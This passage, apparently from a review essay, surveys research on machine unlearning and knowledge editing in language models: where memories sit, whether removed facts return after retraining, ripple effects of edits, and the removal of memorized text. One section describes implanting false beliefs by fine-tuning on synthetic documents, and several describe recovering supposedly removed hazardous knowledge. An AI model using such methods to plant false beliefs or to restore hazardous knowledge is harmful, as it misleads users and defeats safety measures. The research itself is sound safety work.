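The experiment used four unlearning methods on both models, with five runs each. No measure showed a statistically significant difference between the right rows and the wrong ones. With one common method on Llama, for instance, the area was 0.619 for the right rows and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Five runs can't prove that two conditions are equal, but the gaps were small and went in both directions.

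Another possible explanation was that the unlearning methods don't use the location because they train only on final outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the rows to make every feed-forward block produce the same output as in the ideal model. Training the wrong rows worked about as well as training the right ones. A block's output is a sum over its rows, so some rows can cancel what others contribute.

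This is strong evidence that unlearning can produce the same outputs with many different sets of weights. But cancelling a memory leaves it in place, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring back what the models had learned about the invented authors.

### Looking up a fact and reporting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues replied directly to the 2023 result in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), arguing that localization can help if it finds the right mechanism. When a model completes "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", early layers look up his sport and add it to the vector for his name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing, which look for components that affect the output, may pick out the extraction step. An edit there blocks one route to the fact but leaves it available through other routes.

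Guo and colleagues searched for the lookup step in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so the researchers took the feed-forward blocks in those layers as the place where lookup happens. They then trained various parts of the network to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, and its score on MMLU.

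| Weights trained | Sport recalled, usual wording | Sport recalled, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster relative of tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

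Attribution patching seems to remove all of the knowledge, but about three-quarters of it reappears when the question changes to multiple choice. Targeting the fact-lookup blocks works best in that format, though training the whole network comes fairly close. Both methods score below the 25% that a model would get by guessing among four sports, which suggests that these models had partly learned to avoid the answer "basketball".

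The random components failed almost entirely, whereas Lee and colleagues' random rows did well. The two experiments differ in several ways. Guo and colleagues picked whole components instead of rows scattered through the network, and they trained the random selection with settings tuned for causal tracing.

To test relearning, the researchers taught the models wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports for half of these athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the missing knowledge when the edit had followed causal tracing, and about 20% when it had targeted the lookup blocks. Probes also found the original sport in the early layers almost every time after edits guided by output.

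Training the whole network, or a random selection of components, protected against relearning nearly as well as training the lookup blocks. Guo and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that choosing a bad location does harm than that choosing a good one helps. A second relearning test, on facts from CounterFact, could not distinguish the methods because no model recovered more than 7%.

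### Records planted in known weights

Nobody knows for certain where a natural memory sits, so a test of localization needs memories whose location is fixed beforehand. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such a test on a larger scale, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training the models on general text mixed with articles, posts and questions about 1,200 invented people, each with an email address, a phone number and other personal details.

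The researchers divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own non-overlapping 5% of the weights, which they picked individually at random from across most of the network. As in gradient masking, text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while general text could change every weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the memories to be removed were confined to a known 15% of the eligible weights.

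With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized the records well enough to use. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason, because 2% of a billion weights could hold about 72 million bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated. The details of 200 people require far less.

Boglioni and colleagues tested three ordinary unlearning methods:

- AlphaEdit edits feed-forward weights in early and middle layers.
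- MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues also tested, uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- SimNPO trains the whole model to give the unwanted answers less probability.

A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the true location and may change only the planted weights there. It adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

The localization score measures how well a method targets the planted weights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted region shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it. A score of 1 means perfect targeting, and 0.5 means indiscriminate change. The researchers measured targeted change in several ways, such as its size and whether it reversed the change made by training, and used each method's highest score.

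The table shows the results for email addresses. The two middle columns give the share of tokens in the model's answers that match the original ones.

| Method | Model | Localization score | Forget set matched | Retain set matched | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1B | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 1B | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 1B | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
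| OracleGrad | 1B | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 7B | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 7B | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 7B | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 7B | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

The scores for phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences were nearly the same, with no ordinary method above 0.516. SimNPO therefore removed most of the answers while changing weights almost indiscriminately. On the larger model, it also seriously damaged general knowledge. MemFlex appears to equal OracleGrad on the larger model, but it left the answers meant to be kept with a probability close to zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad.

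OracleGrad is guaranteed a high localization score because it can't change any weights outside the target. The other methods' low scores are also partly due to their design. AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit whole grids or modules, so they can't match a pattern of single weights scattered at random. But when Boglioni and colleagues checked these two methods only within the components they edit, the methods were no more precise.

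### Leakage after further training

In the most important test, the researchers fine-tuned each model after unlearning to answer questions about other invented people. The model had memorized these people's records, but they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The researchers then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set it leaked any detail about.

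After fine-tuning, models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large part of the email addresses they were supposed to have forgotten. Models treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten addresses, so the models must still have held the ones they leaked.

For the numerical fields, phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though SimNPO's changes are indiscriminate. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers, an isolated result that Boglioni and colleagues don't explain. For driver's licences, models treated with SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the details of exactly the same people, so some records may be hard to remove with any method. The 7B models leaked much less than the 1B models overall, but the researchers warn that their attack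 may have been too weak for the larger size.

### Changing an answer and erasing a memory

These results are compatible if location matters for erasing a memory but isn't needed for changing an answer. To change an answer, an edit only has to alter the sum that reaches the end of the network, and many sets of weights can do that. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and Lee and colleagues measured whether edits changed answers, and found that location hardly mattered.

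Such a change lasts only while the parts that cancel each other stay matched. In the Eiffel Tower example, layer 6 adds −3 units of Paris to cancel the 3 units from layer 17. If later training on other subjects shrinks layer 6's contribution to −1, then 2 units of Paris return. If the editor had instead reduced layer 17's contribution to zero, no Paris would be left to return. Guo et al. and Boglioni et al. both looked for knowledge that returns in this way and found less of it after edits aimed at the source.

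The evidence that location matters for erasure is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't matter for changing the model's answers. OracleGrad is given the location, but it also uses a different training objective from its rivals, so its advantage may not come from location alone. LACUNA doesn't include the control that Lee and colleagues used, which runs the same objective on an equal number of wrong weights, and Lee and colleagues didn't use LACUNA's leakage test. An experiment with both would show whether aiming at the right weights makes forgetting last. The results for phone numbers and licences already suggest that lasting forgetting doesn't always require it.

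Planted memories may also differ from natural ones. Ghosal and colleagues argued that ordinary training tends to spread a memory over shared features. In LACUNA, a mask prevented this. Models that Boglioni and colleagues trained without masks memorized more of the same records, so the confinement limited learning. The records also describe invented people with few links to anything else the model has learned, whereas a real public figure appears in texts on many subjects. Lee and colleagues' study has the same problem, and they say it is unclear whether their findings extend to models trained in the ordinary way.

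If a natural memory is spread across a large part of the network, knowing exactly where it sits would be of little use in removing it. Boglioni and colleagues concede that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized and that finding them may not always be realistic. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights or modules from the start.

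## Is the memory gone or only out of reach?

Cancelling a memory and erasing it can produce the same answers, so you can't tell which has happened by asking the system a list of questions. One solution is to define erasure by comparison with a system that never had the memory.

### The strict standard and what it costs

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods whose results are indistinguishable, either exactly or within a stated margin, from a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

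By this standard, a lower score on the forget set isn't always better. Suppose a model trained without a novelist's books would still answer 30% of questions about them correctly, because its training data included reviews. A model that refuses every such question scores 0%, which is 30 points below the target.

The standard also has the uncomfortable consequence that unlearning can require removing a general skill. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to make the model unlearn the solutions, the model must also lose whatever improvement it would lack had it been trained without them. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method which blocks the solutions and keeps the skill may be very useful, but they would call it suppression or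 editing rather than unlearning. On this view, losing a skill counts as collateral damage only if the retrained model would have had it.

They also discuss the objection that a retrained model may still answer "forgotten" questions because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. They reply that the model should answer them, since it learned the answers from texts it was allowed to use. The strict standard can therefore demand too much of a developer who wants to keep a useful skill. It can also demand too little to protect a private person whose address appears on several websites, because that person needs a model that doesn't disclose the address, whatever its source.

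### Whether any method can reach it

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that methods which use only the forget set can't meet the standard in general for models that learn in stages, as chat assistants do. Two models trained on the same data in a different order differ slightly before unlearning, and unlearning can magnify the difference.

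Suppose the correct answer to a question in the forget set is 1, and one model answers 0.98 and the other 1.01. Gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with its sign reversed, pushes each answer further from 1 in proportion to its current error. If each step enlarges the error by 10%, the errors are about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The models then answer −1.35 and 2.17, so at most one of them can match the retrained model.

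The proof covers linear models with more weights than training examples. The evidence for language models is experimental. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets, one of which taught them to refuse unsafe requests. They used that dataset first, second, third or last in training, then made every model unlearn it in the same way. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in a school mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last.

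In a smaller experiment, they taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer, along with a refusal, and made it unlearn one wording. In four of the six training orders they tried, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, both did. So the method's effect, suppressing either one wording or the content behind it, depended on the model's training history, which the person applying the method may not know.

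The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, or those that prepare for removal during training, as selective gradient masking does. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, examine methods that minimize the loss on the retain set minus ρ times the loss on the forget set. With ρ at zero, this is simply retraining. Any higher value pushes the model past the ideal. In linear regression with one forgotten example, the answer to some question a then misses the retrained model's answer by

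gap = ρ k_af e / (n − ρ k_ff)

Here n is the number of training examples, and e is the error that the retrained model would make on the forgotten example. k_af is the overlap between the forgotten example and question a, and k_ff measures how distinctive the forgotten example is compared with the retained data. The more a question overlaps with the forgotten example, the further its answer is from the ideal.

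In this linear case, a single step calculated from the curvature of the loss on the retain set produces exactly the retrained model. For large networks, that calculation usually takes too much computation and gives only an approximation. Developers can't rely on simpler checks either. In experiments on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning methods could produce models that matched the retrained model's loss on the forget set, or had similar weights, and still behaved differently from it.

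### Other wordings and other languages

When researchers have no retrained model for comparison, they look for signs that some of the memory remains. The simplest sign is that the model gives the answer again when someone rewords the question. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined "Who's Harry Potter", a 2023 model whose developers had trained it to forget the novels. The model still retained more knowledge of them than a baseline, and the gap between it and the original model looked smaller on trivia questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends such checks to aliases and equivalent descriptions, because a model that no longer states a fact directly may still reveal it through them.

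Translating the questions is a more demanding check. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 questions about each of 200 invented people and translated all 3,800 from English into nine other languages. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the answers in eight of the ten languages, then made it unlearn some of them in the same eight, keeping Spanish and Afrikaans only for testing.

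The table shows what happened to facts that the model no longer gave in one of the eight languages. The method is negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

| Share of facts to be forgotten | Still given in another trained language | Still given in Spanish or Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 10% |
| 3% | 37% | 12% |
| 5% | 31% | 15% |

These are averages over the eight starting languages. Facts missing in English were the least likely to survive in other languages, at no more than 17%, compared with up to 44% for facts missing in Tamil or Hebrew. The first row is based on only about 38 questions per language. Some surviving answers may also be lucky guesses, since the invented people's nationalities, cities and other details came from fixed lists.

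The lower figures for Spanish and Afrikaans don't mean that removal worked better there. Hwang and colleagues also measured how well the probability of the right answer separates forgotten facts from kept ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. With 1% of the facts to be forgotten, NPO scored 0.99 in the trained languages and 0.70 in Spanish and Afrikaans. At 5%, the scores were 0.65 and 0.51, so the model treated both kinds of fact almost alike in Spanish and Afrikaans. The model may store a fact once and retrieve it in several languages, or store a partly separate copy for each. Either way, a test in one language can miss knowledge that a test in another would reveal.

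### Traces in the activations

A model can pass many tests of this kind and still recover the memory. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent to reduce the score of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a forget set from 78.9 to 0. Changes to the prompt didn't reverse this, but further training raised the score to 78.2. The further training also reduced the average distance between the model's activations and the original model's, measured along their main directions, from 31.7 to 1.0. This return to nearly the old internal state suggests that the old structure was still available.

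Finding no trace of a memory is weaker evidence than finding one. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that classifiers trained on activations find little of the removed knowledge in models treated with RMU, the method that scrambles activations, yet some prompts still elicit it. The weights can therefore still hold knowledge that these classifiers don't detect.

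### Bringing back some facts to test for others

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of information. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a procedure has removed this, the weights afterwards should give no clue whether the training texts had said 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one of them tells us about the other.

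Nobody can directly measure whether a large model's weights still hold a memory, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They take facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them randomly into two groups. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on the first, and test it on the second. Retraining can undo a general habit of withholding answers, but it can't teach the facts in the second group. If the model can recall those facts again, its weights must have still held them after unlearning.

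They tested Llama 3 8B on facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

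The rate was at least 88% for every method, provided it had done little damage to other knowledge. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing on a four-option test already yields 25% accuracy, but most of the knowledge did return. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

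Two controls make the result convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and trained a model on one group of them. The model had never seen any of the birthdays before, and its accuracy on the other group never exceeded 31.2%, so the test itself adds little knowledge. In the second, they built a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught it birthdays through the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold them. The test raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%.

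Birthdays learned through ordinary fine-tuning behaved differently from pretrained facts. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. After the third, RMU, most of the birthdays were still recoverable. Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, but if the difference is general, experiments that first teach a model about invented people, including the study by Hwang and colleagues, would make removal look easier than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

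The test can also miss hidden knowledge if a separate mechanism blocks access to each fact, because undoing some of these mechanisms would leave the others in place. And the test doesn't suit skills such as programming, which researchers can't easily divide into independent items.

### What later tests found

Most studies since 2025 have confirmed that supposedly removed knowledge comes back, sometimes with very little help. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* calls this a consistent finding. In *BLUR* (2025), models regained some knowledge of hazardous biology after training on harmless, general text that didn't contain the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to shared syntax. The email address leaks in LACUNA followed the same pattern.

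Unlearned knowledge is often easy to recover, but not always, and methods that look equally good at first can differ in how much returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on the forget set. Less knowledge returned in the models whose unlearning had also targeted minor components of the activations. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method after which training on part of the forget set recovered little of the rest. Models trained with selective gradient masking took about as long to relearn biology as models that had never seen the biology articles.

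### Networks whose weights can be read

Nobody can yet look through a language model's weights and see whether a fact is there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to allow it. Each had two layers and learned a logical formula such as

(x₆ ∧ x₁₅ ∧ x₁₁ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₀ ∧ x₇) ∨ (x₁₂ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁₄ ∧ x₁ ∧ x₁₃ ∧ x₈)

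Each of the sixteen variables is true or false, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula is true when all four variables in any one bracket are true. Each bracket, or clause, represents one fact. After training, a researcher can see the clauses in the first layer, where some neurons have large positive weights on exactly the variables in one clause. Other neurons suppress false positives.

Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget one clause but still recognize the others. One method was gradient ascent. In another, they trained a copy further on the target clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original weights. For comparison, they also used distillation, training a fresh network to imitate the old one on the remaining clauses.

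The table covers formulas whose clauses share no variables. In the middle column, 0 means the clause-detecting neurons kept the same pattern of weights, and 1 means the new pattern bore no resemblance to the old one. The last column shows how often further training on only the other clauses restored the network's ability to detect the missing clause at least 80% of the time.

| Method | Change in the stored pattern | Clause returned |
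|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | never |

After gradient ascent or a task vector, the networks no longer recognized the clause, yet the pattern of the weights that encoded it had barely changed. The measure of change does not account for the overall size of the weights, so the methods may have weakened the pattern, but they did not erase it.

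Kodama and colleagues compared how the weights moved during erasure with how they moved during the later training, to check whether the clause had returned only because small random changes undid a small edit. On average, between 91% and 100% of the later movement lay along the same line as the erasure, whereas random movement would average about 42% for a clause of four variables. This measure doesn't distinguish reversing the erasure from continuing it, but reversal is the natural reading because the clause often returned. Kodama and colleagues suggest that clauses share features, so training on the other clauses restores features that the erased clause also uses.

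These networks are far simpler than language models, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the finding carries over. But the networks show directly how an item can remain stored after common unlearning methods have removed its effect on behaviour.

### Recovered or rebuilt?

If a model produces a fact again after unlearning, the fact may not have remained in its weights. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so researchers may teach it what they meant to test for. Feng and colleagues recommend adding as little information as possible during testing, and warn that current evaluations may understate or overstate the success of unlearning.

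Deeb and Roger's random birthdays avoid this problem. Their historical dates are more vulnerable to it, because a model that knows when a war ended can narrow down the year of the peace treaty. There is no control to compare against, because every copy of Llama 3 was trained on text about these events. But deduction is unlikely to restore accuracy almost to its original level, so it probably explains only a small part of the recovery.

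The best control is a model retrained without the forgotten data, and *UNO* (2025) used one with image generators. After the same brief additional training, unlearned models produced more of the forgotten kind of face than the control did, which suggests that some memory of it remained. With handwritten digits, they produced less of the forgotten digit than the control did. This also falls short of the strict standard, because a model that learns a digit unusually slowly can be told apart from one that never saw it. Each result comes from a single run.

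Even a perfect removal might leave a recognizable gap. In the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's essay about the test, one reader imagined a magical scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The reader suggested that this might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, which a little training on the novels would fill. Roger answered that removal gives little protection if the knowledge is that easy to restore.

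Under the definition based on information, the weights still contain the missing answers if the gap left by the removal determines them. Researchers could test this by training the model on the real story and on an altered version. If the gap only marks where such knowledge would go, the model should learn both equally quickly.

Holism of content raises a different problem, because related facts can imply the missing one. A model that no longer stores the fact that Anna is Ben's sister can still infer it from the facts that both are children of Clara. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial in such a case, and deep only if the target can't be deduced from the facts the model retains. The strict standard allows the inference if the facts about Clara are in the retain set, since a retrained model could make it too, but for someone who wants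 the relationship kept secret, the unlearning has failed.

To prevent the inference, the developer has to remove at least one of the facts about Clara. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from a target to find which supporting facts to cut. Each cut removes a fact that nobody had asked to remove.

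## What else changes when one thing is removed?

If a developer removes a singer's birthplace from a model, the model's answer about her home state should change too, but its answer about her mother's name and its arithmetic should stay the same. An edit can therefore fail by changing too little or too much. Measuring these side effects also tests the strong holist claim that removing anything from a network also removes the rest. If that claim is true, a model that loses most of the target should lose about as much of everything else.

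### Facts that depend on the edited fact

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits from 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts up to two steps away. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of answer should then change:

- Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
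- The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
- The same should hold for Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name.

After an edit to a fact about Prince, two kinds of fact should stay the same. Tyka Nelson should still be his sister, and his mother should still be the same person. Other edits have far more consequences. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France would also change the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome, and much else.

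Cohen and colleagues ran three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the edited fact but often failed to change other facts that followed from it. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best. This suggests that the models could infer many of the consequences when the fact was in their context, but that editing the weights did not make the fact available for those inferences.

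Researchers still use the test, but its scores need careful interpretation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The test counts consequences only for edits that succeeded, so the scores in this study are based on between 18 and 99 edits. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could therefore score better than one that succeeds on nearly all edits.

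RippleEdits also tests for side effects where a person would expect them, such as among relatives. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that side effects mainly follow correlations inside the network, which may not match the connections people see. Consistent with this, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that making a model forget one person or brand can damage what it knows about seemingly unrelated ones if their internal representations overlap.

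### Too much and too little at once

Removing facts raises the same two problems as changing them. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that handle both text and images and made them forget facts about 250 well-known subjects, including people, landmarks and films. They then asked the models about the target facts, facts two steps from those (such as the state that contains a singer's birthplace), and 500 related subjects that the models should still know.

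The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B when both the unlearning and the questions used only text. The last two methods train the model to prefer a false answer or to say that it doesn't know.

| Unlearning method | Target facts | Two-step questions | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 53.1% | 67.4% |
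| Preferring false answers | 58.9% | 57.4% | 71.6% |
| Saying "I don't know" | 52.9% | 54.2% | 70.1% |

The model lost one point of accuracy on related subjects for every 1.6 to 2.6 points it lost on the target. This damage is serious but less than the strong holist claim predicts, and its size depends on the method. Accuracy fell much less on two-step questions than on direct ones. With NPO, it fell by about 17 points on two-step questions, compared with 35 on the target facts. The same training therefore damaged knowledge it should have spared and also failed to remove some of the two-step answers.

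Liu and colleagues also ran ten general tests, and most scores barely changed. The largest drop was on a set of school science questions, where gradient ascent lowered the score from 74.3 to 68.5. But these results come from a lighter form of training, which changes only a small set of added weights and removes less. After gradient ascent with this method, the model still answered 67.2% of the target questions correctly, so the small general damage accompanied a fairly weak removal.

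### What a consistent belief requires

A model can repeat a new fact without using it for anything. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how deeply models held false facts that the researchers had implanted. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

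To test whether a belief would survive pressure, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the activations for the implanted statement resembled those for true statements.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was to argue for the fact in the prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, the editing method that protects directions used by existing knowledge. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the fact as true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

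When prompted, the model used the false fact in its tasks but often gave it up under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every measure, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. After training on documents, the model usually applied the fact to distant questions and defended it in argument. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes could not distinguish the most plausible of these implanted facts from true ones.

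The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because it changes one short association at a time, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single-sentence claims before using it. But making many more edits per claim, each worded differently, did not reliably help.

The documents have an advantage partly because they settle questions the false fact leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. As Quine argued, logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to revise. Slocum and colleagues therefore began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true, and every document had to agree with it. Variety also mattered, since training on paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions,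 but much less well for distant consequences.

Training limited to rank-one changes to the weights, which are very simple and have the same form as a ROME edit, also implanted strong beliefs if it went through the documents ten times. So direct editing may fail because it doesn't train the model on the consequences of a fact, and a more elaborate change to the weights might not help.

Even training on documents had trouble with false claims that contradict much other knowledge. A model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Holism of content predicts roughly this, since a belief with many connections is hard to replace when so much else in the system still supports it.

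Training on the documents also made the model bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. After researchers implanted a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model could mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages and starting each document with a special tag made such mentions much rarer, but still somewhat more common than in the original model. So a direct edit tends to leave a belief's consequences unchanged, while training thorough enough to change them can affect unrelated conversations.

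### Recitation, reasoning and arithmetic

Damage to skills is harder to foresee, because a skill may share structure with a memory on a different subject. The clearest example comes from an attempt to remove a whole kind of memory, text that a model can recite word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, separated the parts of a network that support recitation from those that support more general work.

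Curvature describes how quickly the loss rises as someone moves the weights away from where training left them. Near that point, a step of size s in some direction raises the loss by about

½ c s²

where c is the curvature in that direction. In a narrow valley, for example, curvature is high across the valley and low along its floor.

The loss on a single memorized passage has high curvature, because small changes to the weights easily break exact recall. But averaged over many texts, a direction that carries a memory can be much flatter than one that supports a general skill. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for 999 other texts. Its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction, which supports grammar, has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 texts, so its average is 2. Each memorized passage tends to have its own sharp direction, so removing the directions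 that are flattest on average should remove many such passages at once, without anyone having to list them.

Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. For each grid of weights W that they studied, they recorded which directions were common in its inputs (the matrix A) and to which directions in its outputs the loss was most sensitive (the matrix G). A is the same kind of matrix as M in ROME's formula. They then wrote W as a sum of simple pieces:

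W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each vⱼ is an input direction taken from A, each uᵢ is an output direction taken from G, and Cᵢⱼ is the amount of that piece in W. If λᵢ is the strength of uᵢ in G and μⱼ is the strength of vⱼ in A, the estimated curvature of the piece is λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in two of the grids in each feed-forward block in layers 23 to 25. The method needs no forget set, although they used some memorized passages to choose the layers.

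The edit reduced the share of memorized test passages that the model could complete exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose any settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on various kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
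| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

These ranges cover selected tests, and the full results are more mixed. On a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the average score fell by only 2.4 points, but multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score. The score for counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, and the score for following directions, which also requires counting steps, fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

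An arithmetic word problem shows how specific the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorizes sums or calculates them using directions that few other tasks use. The edit would remove both. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a short guide to the experiment, compares this to people relying on multiplication tables. The edit barely changed recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced recall of companies' chief executives by 78%. Facts that the model uses less often also appear to depend more on the flat directions.

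BalancedSubnet, a narrower method that learns which weights to switch off from a list of passages to forget, did less harm to arithmetic. It cut the score on school mathematics problems from 67.5% to 61.0%, while the curvature edit cut it to 44.7%. But after BalancedSubnet, the model could still recite 60% of the historical quotations, and its replies to prompts from memorized passages were often just the word "measure" over and over.

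Removal can even improve a model. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with wrong labels on a tenth of its pictures, so it had to memorize those labels. After a curvature edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the correct one for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

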